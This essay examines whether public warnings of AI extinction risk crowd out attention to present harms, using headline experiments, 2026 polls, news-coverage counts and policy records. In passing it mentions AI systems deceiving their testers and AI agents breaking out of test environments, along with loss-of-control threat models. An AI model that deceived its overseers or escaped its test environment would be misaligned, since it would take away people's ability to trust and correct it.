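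Attention to extinction risk could displace attention to present harms or increase it. A story about an AI system that deceived its testers may remind readers of chatbot scams, much as war stories reminded them of the recession. Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, used polls from 1958 to 2020 and found that issues on the American public agenda mostly compete. Issues of material security were more likely to compete than issues of "postmaterialist" values, such as rights and self-expression, which were more likely to rise together. It is hard to say which result applies here, because extinction concerns physical survival while discrimination concerns rights.

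Voters may not treat extinction risk and present harms as separate issues. In the autumn of 2026 the data scientist David Shor ranked 39 issues by their importance to American voters, with AI as a single entry. It came 22nd, about level with crime, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. If voters also think of AI as a single issue, stories about extinction may take attention from crime or immigration without reducing attention to deepfakes.

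Displacement can also run the other way. An editor who regards extinction as science fiction has no reason to assign a reporter to it, so nobody at the paper learns to question the people who predict it. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by the science writer Philip Ball, describes a September 2026 interview on the BBC's *Newsnight* in which Geoffrey Hinton said that a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", and the presenter could only reply "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the extinction story comes from the AI industry and wants journalists to challenge it. People who take extinction seriously should want the same, because a reporter who knew the subject would have asked where the 10% came from.

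### Share and amount

Suppose newspapers publish 100 stories about AI one year and 300 the next, and the share on present harms falls from 80% to 50%, so that the number of those stories rises from 80 to 150. If 80% of AI stories would have been about present harms without any talk of extinction, the possibilities look like this:

| AI stories without extinction talk | Of these, on present harms | Effect of extinction talk on the actual 150 |
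|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 70 more |
| 188 | 150 | None |
| 300 | 240 | 90 fewer |

In the example, the rise from 80 to 150 refutes the claim that journalists have stopped covering present harms. It also bears on a claim by Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote as saying that a complete focus on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". If she meant that present harms got less coverage than before, she could be wrong, as the example shows. If she meant that they got less than they would have without any talk of extinction, she is right only if the papers would then have published more than 187 AI stories. The real figures, including those gathered by the researcher Erich Grunewald, belong with the evidence on coverage and funding.

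An increase in the amount of coverage of present risks doesn't answer critics who object to its *share* of attention. Mittelstadt and Wachter said that experts on present risks had received much less attention than Hinton, which could be true even in a year when coverage of those risks doubled. Prominence matters too, because a front page has room for the same number of stories however many appear inside.

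Other critics object to how extinction talk describes AI, an objection that counting news stories cannot settle. According to The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, speculation about AI that escapes control helps people avoid thinking about AI that obeys. Its example is Lavender, which the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. People gave those orders, but readers could grow used to thinking of AI as something that acts by itself even if a newspaper published more stories about Lavender than ever. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the technology journalist Karl Bode (2026) makes a different complaint, which more coverage of deepfakes would not address either. He thinks the press has missed a deadlier story, which is that American regulators no longer function.

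### Seats at a meeting

When a summit has a fixed number of sessions, a smaller share for present harms always means fewer sessions on them. If the host of a ten-session summit cuts that share from 80% to 50%, the people who work on present harms lose three sessions.

Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that the 2023 British summit emphasised existential risk, but they think this is what one should expect from an international meeting, since climate summits also put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because governments discuss habitat loss at other meetings, under a separate biodiversity treaty. Whether discriminatory software has a comparable forum depends on what other meetings exist and who attends them.

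Who is invited to the first meeting may matter more than its schedule. Those who attend propose topics for the second meeting, and officials hire staff and commission reports to address those topics. Stix and Maas argued in 2021 that AI policy was flexible because it was new, and that early framings of the problem could become hard to change.

A summit host who finds extinction from AI far-fetched may hold no session on it and invite nobody who can defend or criticise the case for it. Delegates then learn nothing about the risk. Some researchers complained that this happened at the Paris summit in 2025.

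### What the law counts as AI

A definition can leave out a danger even when everyone involved cares about it. For example, a law on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would not cover either the Dutch benefits software or Robodebt. Newsom vetoed the bill partly because, he said, its focus on the biggest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as disruptive. Swoboda and colleagues agree that a law could, in principle, apply only once AI reached some future level of capability, but they saw little sign that politicians were taking this approach.

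A narrow AI law displaces attention to present harms only if lawmakers then decide that AI has been dealt with, or if the law overrides broader rules. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration without relying on an AI law, and a new law on frontier models would not have removed its power to do so.

Conversely, a law written around present harms may list the uses of AI it covers, such as hiring, lending and welfare, and so miss a general-purpose model that the developer is still testing and has not sold. A company could train a dangerous system and run it on its own computers without the law applying. A government that dismissed loss of control as science fiction would have no reason to look for this gap.

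### Money and staff

Zhu thought budgets were the best measure of which issues had taken priority, because a government cannot spend the same money twice. Specialists' time is limited too, and specialists may be harder to find than money. An engineer who spends a month testing whether a model will help someone make a virus cannot spend that month checking a bank's lending software.

It is less clear that money spent on extinction risk would otherwise have gone to present harms from AI. Many longtermist donors also consider causes unrelated to AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, points out that doubts about extinction from AI strengthen the relative case for working on poverty, global health or climate change, as well as on immediate harms from AI. So a grant to study loss of control may displace spending on malaria nets rather than work on discrimination.

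Dismissing extinction risk also affects hiring, because an agency that does not believe in the risk will not employ anyone to look for it and will therefore find no evidence of it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that after 60 years without self-improving or strategically misaligned AI, people should be more sceptical of near-term catastrophe. But the lack of observed danger is evidence against it only to the extent that someone has looked, and for most of those 60 years there was no system worth testing. The incidents of 2026 have also made it harder to claim that such AI has not appeared.

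*Why They Disagree* (2025) broke down speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Six speakers argued that complacency and denial were delaying safety work, while one argued that speculation about an AI uprising obscured present harms. These counts depend heavily on who was speaking, but they show that people worried about extinction also complain that their concerns are neglected.

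### Do companies promote the fear?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Critics accuse leading AI companies of frightening governments into adopting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). According to 404 Media, Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had described AI as "a real and mysterious creature". Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses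 Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks was still making the charge in August 2026, when Fortune (2026) called him the former AI czar.

Critics on the left suspect the companies of something different. The writer Richard Seymour, quoted in *The Nation*, calls exaggerated AI threats corporate hype that hides the human purposes behind the technology. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", objecting to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Sacks thinks fear produces too much regulation, while *Nature*'s editors thought it helped companies avoid regulation. Both could be right only if the companies wanted light rules for themselves and heavy rules for everyone else.

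The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. He also says the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. Mowshowitz adds that AI companies discourage their employees from discussing extinction in public, so the most worried have to resign first. Evan Hubinger, however, was still working at Anthropic when he put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10%.

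These replies refute the idea that companies invented the fear to sell software, but some companies may still benefit from it. A chief executive can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and also prefer the safety law that most harms competitors. Alexander thinks a corporate plot of this sort would be incredibly dumb, but a coordinated slowdown, which some companies now propose, might help today's leaders keep their lead. Ball's version of the complaint holds up best because it doesn't depend on a plot. He thinks Silicon Valley has spread a myth about its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe the myth itself.

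Looking at the rules a company supports would be more useful. According to The Decoder, the quarrel over Clark's essay seems to have been connected to Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California transparency law that requires disclosures and protects whistleblowers. That support is poor evidence of regulatory capture, because the law's main duties fall on large developers of frontier models, including Anthropic. Support for a licence that only three or four companies could obtain, or for a ban on releasing models for anyone to download, would be better evidence. Rules on present harms can also favour large companies, since a costly bias audit is easier for a company with a large legal department.

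Companies and investors can also gain from dismissing extinction risk. Swoboda and colleagues report that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said current problems with AI deserved our full attention. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 Sacks argued competition had disproved the "doomer" story, because the best models performed about equally well and none was pulling far ahead. This is some evidence against one machine outpacing all the others and taking over, but not against a bioweapon or several companies each losing control of a system. By September 2026 Sacks was calling the fears "a panic", in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. If governments accepted this view, the companies would be left to examine the risk by themselves.

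### When the two concerns help each other

Present harms may make a catastrophe more likely. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrowed the idea of a "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond, even if it would not destroy humanity itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to use nuclear or biological weapons.

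They traced several routes by which AI that already existed could do this:

- Social media algorithms spread false claims and deepen political divisions, so the public is less willing to follow health advice in a pandemic worse than COVID-19.
- Cheap facial recognition helps a government to watch everyone, which could make a repressive regime very hard to remove.
- Competition over AI leads states and companies to neglect safety, and the habit persists until someone builds a system capable of taking over.

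Only the last of these routes requires superintelligence, and only at its end. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offered the routes as a hypothesis and did not estimate how much any of them adds to the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, reports an average estimate of 12.8% for the likelihood of catastrophic harm from false information, against 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities. These are opinions about catastrophes, which may fall far short of extinction. The argument fits disinformation and surveillance well, but it is hard to see how a biased hiring program brings extinction closer. Someone who cared about biased hiring only because of extinction risk would therefore have little reason to keep caring about it.

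People can also support the same measure for different reasons, as Stix and Maas proposed with their "incompletely theorized agreement". They suggested this might work in areas including military AI, disinformation and limits on technology that manipulates people's opinions. A civil liberties campaigner might want those limits to protect voters now, while a longtermist might fear that a future government could use the technology to make its values permanent. An article in The Nation treats talk of extinction as a way of avoiding the real problem, but it also calls for governments to nationalise AI companies and build an international system against proliferation. Many people who fear extinction would support at least part of that.

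Stix and Maas acknowledged weaknesses in the arrangement. Partners who never discuss why they agree may not notice when they no longer do. The arrangement is meant for urgent cases and may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. It can also produce a vague promise of "responsible AI" that commits nobody to anything, an outcome Stix and Maas considered the worst.

Worries about different AI dangers may also reinforce each other in people's minds. Someone who learns that chatbots deceive their testers may find it easier to believe that they deceive customers. The survey experiments discussed next mostly support this, or at least find no displacement. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they do not establish what happens inside institutions.

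The argument that the two concerns support each other is weakest when they compete for a fixed budget. An agency with £10 million might spend £2 million on audits that would catch both discrimination and deception. But every pound of the remaining £8 million that it spent on biosecurity tests would be a pound less for investigating welfare software. More shared projects would reduce the amount in dispute but would probably not eliminate it.

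Some measures that address one concern conflict with the other, regardless of budget. Gebru and her co-authors wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs so that outsiders could hold them to account. Someone worried about bioweapons may want some of that information kept secret. Stix and Maas listed norms for publishing AI research as a possible area of agreement, but any agreement there may not last.

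### When growth displaces both

Each camp may be wrong to blame the other for displacing its concerns. A government that wants economic growth, or wants to beat another country, may see rules on discrimination and rules on frontier models as the same kind of obstacle. When Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, he said it could burden California's AI companies and hold back innovation. Sacks complained that state regulation damaged start-ups, and a law against biased hiring software could do that as easily as one against dangerous models.

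Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expected an AI arms race to divert attention and money from other dangers. They compared this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when some writers feared that governments were neglecting climate change and nuclear proliferation. A race also gives each competitor a reason to release systems before testing them properly, which is a problem whether the worry is bias or loss of control.

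The records that could show whether talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms could also show whether growth and rivalry are displacing both. If they are, we would expect governments to cut funding for discrimination regulators and model testers at about the same time, while spending more on data centres and chips. Both kinds of displacement could also happen together. Officials whose safety budget has just shrunk have more reason to fight over the remainder, and each camp would then believe the other was taking money that a finance ministry had already moved elsewhere.

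## Do warnings of extinction make people less worried about present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) is the main test of whether warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, found that headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one but did not consistently reduce their concern about harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

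### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect participants' answers.

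Participants then rated catastrophic outcomes, present harms and benefits. In the first study, they said how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each one. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third study, they asked all three questions.

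Reading extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. These increases are modest, at 6% to 7% of the scale's range, but participants had read only five short items.

The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of 69 tests would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by luck alone, so they also calculated p-values adjusted for this.

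| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | p-value | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
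| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, so people who had read about extinction tended to rate present harms slightly higher, but only the first result remains statistically significant after the adjustment. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the study to support the claim in its title. The study better supports the weaker claim that the two worries do not compete.

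The best support in these experiments for the distraction argument comes from the second study, in which extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points, although the adjusted p-value only just missed the threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study did not replicate this result. Its p-value implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely among the people it sampled. But half the participants in the second study were British and the third study had none, so British readers may react differently. The two results are also harder to compare because each person rated one statement about present harms in the second study and several in the third.

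The other main finding is that participants in every group of the third study thought AI more capable of causing present harms than catastrophic ones, and thought present harms more likely. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that people were "much more worried" about present risks. This fits the ratings of capability and likelihood, but participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. Such similar scores for human extinction and biased software are odd, and suggest that a ten-point scale has too little room at the top to measure how bad people think extinction would be.

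### What five headlines can show

The control group read nothing, so the experiments apparently measured the effect of reading extinction stories compared with reading no stories. In a newspaper with limited space, an extinction story may replace one about benefit claimants. To test the effect of that replacement, researchers would need to compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms.

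Rating scales also let participants give high ratings to both dangers without having to say which should get a regulator's time. Some of the studies asked people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but Hoes and Gilardi based their test of distraction on the ratings. Signatures would have been weak evidence anyway, since people worried about either danger could support such a petition.

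The participants were volunteers from two rich countries who had signed up with Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research. They read the headlines once, in the first half of 2024, long before AI agents began breaking out of their test environments. None of the three studies set out to recruit legislators, officials or editors. In the university's announcement, Hoes was more careful than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present problems.

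### A finite pool of worry?

Years of news about extinction might make people less worried about present harms, even if reading five headlines does not. The psychologist Elke Weber argued that people have a "finite pool of worry", so when they become more afraid of one danger they become less afraid of another, even if the second danger is as great as before. If she is right, a long run of extinction stories could reduce concern about fraud or discrimination too slowly for a short experiment to detect.

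Most research on whether one worry displaces another deals with climate change, and the Covid-19 pandemic was a hard test of the idea. For *Effect of "Finite Pool of Worry" and COVID-19 on UK Climate Change Perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, a few months into the pandemic. They found little sign that concern about climate change had diminished, and participants considered climate change a bigger threat than Covid-19.

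In *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found that people paid less attention to climate change as they paid more to the pandemic, but did not worry less about climate change. The same could happen with AI. Someone might stay just as worried about deepfakes but talk only about extinction when AI comes up, and a survey of worries would not detect that shift in attention.

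The evidence from economic shocks is less clear. Kahn and Kotchen (2011), in *Business Cycle Effects on Concern About Climate Change*, found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people searched Google more often for "unemployment" and less often for "global warming". During the same recession, the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that there was solid evidence of global warming fell from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009. But Mildenberger and Leiserowitz (2017), in *Public Opinion on Climate Change*, followed one group of Americans from 2008 to 2011 and found little connection between falling belief in global warming and economic troubles in people's own lives or local areas. They thought changes in what politicians were saying better explained the decline.

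This research counts against a strict version of the finite pool, in which every new worry must push out an old one. It is less reassuring about AI, because by 2020 people had been hearing about climate change for decades, while worries about chatbots or biased software are newer and may be easier to displace.

### Which warnings move people to act

People can worry about a risk without acting on it, and some of those who fear extinction have begun to doubt that talking about it helps their cause. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most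 and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was also the worst or second-worst theme in most age groups and other subgroups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

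Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality and mental health joined existential risk in the bottom half, so this result doesn't show that present harms beat extreme risks. Job losses from AI are also still largely a forecast. With only three messages per theme, one low-scoring message can pull down the average sharply, as happened with mental health. One of its messages, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored so poorly that the theme's average rises to zero without it, meaning people chose the other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

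The test also measured which messages people preferred, without requiring anyone to sign anything. In focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State, and they have a stake in how people campaign on AI. They say they belong to the AI safety community and were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They plan to mobilise people over everyday harms, then turn that pressure into safety tests, audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. The test supports this plan, which is a reason for caution, although people who fear extinction had no obvious reason to want their own warning to come last.

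Their explanation is less well supported than the result itself. They argue that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have trouble with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. They suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction, but admit that they have no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms in the case of AI. Hoes and Gilardi's participants did respond to extinction headlines, at least by changing their ratings. A simpler explanation is that people can believe such a warning and still not know what to do about it.

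Under the plan, attention to present harms could also make people less worried about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign about chatbots and children may lead only to age limits and content warnings, which would calm the public without giving any regulator the means to examine a dangerous model.

### Four polls on extinction

Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about extinction in 2026. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll from before September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The news outlet Politico commissioned another days after the resignation, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the main result of a third, and Al-Ahed News' *Poll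 Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* gives its dates and sample. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) covers a fourth, by the polling firm Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for strong AI rules.

| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Question, in paraphrase | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
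| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk of AI destroying humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Data for Progress, October | Over 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio | Could AI eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival? | 60% to 65% agree, depending on the state |

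Between June and late September the headline figure rose from 27% to 73%. Some of the rise may be real, given the news in between, but the questions differ too much to tell how much. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably tell The Argument that it isn't likely and tell Quinnipiac that they are somewhat concerned about it. Politico's figure depends on which answers are counted, since 37% saw at least a significant risk and 63% at least a moderate one. In a survey the Future of Life Institute (2025) published the previous autumn, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it "without proper safeguards", but significant harm could fall far short of extinction.

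The Nation quotes David Shor as saying that 64% of voters think it very or somewhat likely "that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival", but gives no date or sample. Shor runs Blue Rose Research, as Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* notes. The firm's slides from early 2026, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), do not include this finding, though they do report that 64% of people think "things in America are rigged for the elite". Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports another 64%, the share of adults who told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that AI was developing too fast. Shor's number is plausible next to Politico's 63%, but it is poor evidence that two-thirds of voters expect extinction, because its sample and date are unknown and "could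 pose a threat" is a much weaker statement than "will probably kill us".

### How the question changes the answer

Blue Rose's slides show that answers depend heavily on how a question is phrased. When the firm asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. When it asked about the "future development" of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. In March 2026, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year at all. Anyone concerned about losing a job to AI should also be concerned about losing a job, so the mention of AI seems to have produced some of the worry.

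Support for a pause varies in the same way. When Data for Progress described to likely voters a bill that would temporarily halt advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, 68% backed it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. A week later, 48% of the adults in Politico's poll favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

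The order of people's concerns is just as unstable. When the Associated Press and NORC asked people to judge each priority separately, about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. When Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose, jobs came first and extinction last, though the researchers asked about persuasive messages rather than priorities. Quinnipiac found that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

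AI ranks much lower still when people compare it with all other issues. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named it as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but left AI off that list, so almost everyone who expected extinction had other priorities. They may not have meant what they said about extinction, or they may have thought that voting would change nothing. A commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a forum discussion of an older YouGov poll, compared this with climate change, saying that over half of young people in one survey had said humanity was doomed, yet Europe's green parties had seen no huge surge in support.

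### Before and after September 2026

The warnings of September 2026 exposed people to far more news about extinction than any researcher could in an experiment. If such news displaces worry about everyday harm, that worry should have fallen. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that 55% of 1,397 adults told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. In late September the figure was 53%, Al-Ahed News reported, a difference well within the margin of error.

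The share of Democrats highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from about half in 2025 to about two-thirds in an Associated Press poll published in mid-September, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. AI also rose in importance relative to other issues, from 29th of 39 in Blue Rose's ranking early in the year to 22nd in Shor's by the autumn.

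These comparisons are rough. Quinnipiac's question covers everything from spam to unemployment, so the answers could fail to show a fall in concern about discrimination. Without an extinction question asked in the same words before and after September, it is also hard to tell how much fear of extinction rose, and a small rise would displace little concern about present harms. Job worries had also been growing. *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (Government Technology, 2026) reports that the share of Americans expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Given that trend, the September figure might have been higher without the extinction news.

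Still, the polls are consistent with the experiments. Among ordinary Americans, fear of extinction and worry about everyday harm can grow together, and there is no good evidence that the fear reduces the worry. There is less evidence from Britain, where the one sign of a reduction may have come from, and even less from poorer countries.

### From public worry to official attention

Editors, lawmakers and diplomats could neglect present harms even if people remained just as worried about them. Hoes and Gilardi chose the headlines in their experiments, a choice editors normally make. If an editor replaced a story about welfare software with one about superintelligence, readers might remain just as worried about welfare software but would know less about it.

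Lawmakers have even more freedom when an issue ranks low with voters. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that elites and institutions then largely determine policy. Public worry about AI was broad in 2026, but few people based their vote on it, so officials could follow their own priorities or those of lobbyists. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* discusses the Zurich experiments alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas have obscured documented social and environmental harms. The experimental findings and this argument could both be right, since the experiments concern what people feel, while the argument is about what institutions examine.

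Officials may also hold different views from the public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of 111 national security experts, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers, which the Future of Life Institute supported. Most considered the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Their answers show that people close to government worry about catastrophe, but not whether they spend less time on fraud or discrimination as a result.

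## Did news coverage, funding and laws move away from present harms?

The records do not show a general move away from present harms after extinction became a public topic in 2023. Journalists wrote about discrimination more often than about extinction, at least until late 2024. Foundations promised more money for work on present harms, and American states passed far more laws on deepfakes and chatbots than on frontier models. But lawmakers in Europe and the United States delayed or vetoed some of the strictest rules on biased software. The main news studies also end about two years before the extinction warnings of September 2026.

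### Searches and followers after spring 2023

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, complained that people were asserting or denying the distraction argument without looking at evidence. He compared the months before and after that spring's surge in extinction talk, using five indicators: government policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and the history of environmentalism. He said he was closer to the camp worried about extinction.

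Searches rose for 11 of the 14 topics, critics and organisations he tracked on the present-harms side. The table gives six of them. The second column compares the months between ChatGPT's launch and the surge with the months after it. The third is his estimate of how searches for a topic change when searches for extinction rise by one standard deviation, after allowing for interest in AI generally. (A standard deviation measures how much interest in a topic usually varies.)

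| Search topic | Change after the surge | Estimated effect of extinction searches |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| AI ethics | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −0.5 | +0.1 |

Copyright offers the strongest support for the argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms. Searches for copyright rose sharply, but Grunewald's estimate suggests they would have risen further without extinction talk. He treated copyright as the only possible exception to his finding, although his estimate for AI ethics is also negative across its whole margin of error.

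He admitted that the estimates unrealistically assume that only general interest in AI affects searches for both extinction and the other topic. Several authors sued AI companies over copyright that summer, after searches for extinction had fallen. That timing could produce a negative link even if neither subject affected the other.

Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Emily Bender, who are critics of the focus on extinction, each had a sudden jump in Twitter followers around the time of the surge or just after it. But people may have followed them for their replies to the extinction warnings, so their larger audiences do not necessarily mean more attention to present harms such as biased software.

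Grunewald recognised that environmentalism was his weakest indicator. Some people argue that extinction risk shouldn't be called a distraction from biased software, because nobody calls climate change a distraction from overfishing. Grunewald thought environmentalists rarely complain that climate change is a distraction because few of them care only about current damage. He wondered whether more of them should, since air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide.

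None of these comparisons can establish cause. ChatGPT had raised interest in almost everything to do with AI, so present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they would have without the focus on extinction risk. Grunewald was also writing only months after the surge, and foundations and legislatures can take longer to change direction. He called each indicator weak by itself and concluded only that together they gave some reason to doubt the distraction argument.

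Nobody seems to have updated his search or follower figures for 2025 or 2026. Follower counts would be harder to interpret now because many academics have left Twitter.

### What journalists covered

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the broadest count of AI dangers in the news. It covers English-language articles published online between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to summarise and classify the harms in each article, and one article could count in several categories. They found harms in 16,312 articles from 27 countries.

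| Category | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, deception, political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Overreliance, mental health, loss of human contact | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse images, weapons advice | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
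| Environmental | Energy, water, mining | 1.9% |

Discrimination alone appeared in 13.0% of the articles, nearly twice the share for existential risks. When the researchers checked 1,060 harms by hand, they found that GPT-4o had put about 15% in a clearly wrong category. The sevenfold gap between societal and existential risks could remain after correcting errors of that size, but the small gap between content safety and existential risks might not. The researchers could also download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls. More importantly for the distraction argument, the shares cover the whole period together, so they cannot show whether present harms received a smaller share of coverage after spring 2023.

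In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, applied a different set of categories to 12,385 articles from six countries over the same months. Among American articles, 20.2% covered discrimination and toxic content, and 20.0% covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The second figure includes coverage of ordinary unreliability as well as extinction. In these safety stories, left-leaning outlets reported that chatbots' safeguards were easy to break, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on dangerous abilities and extinction.

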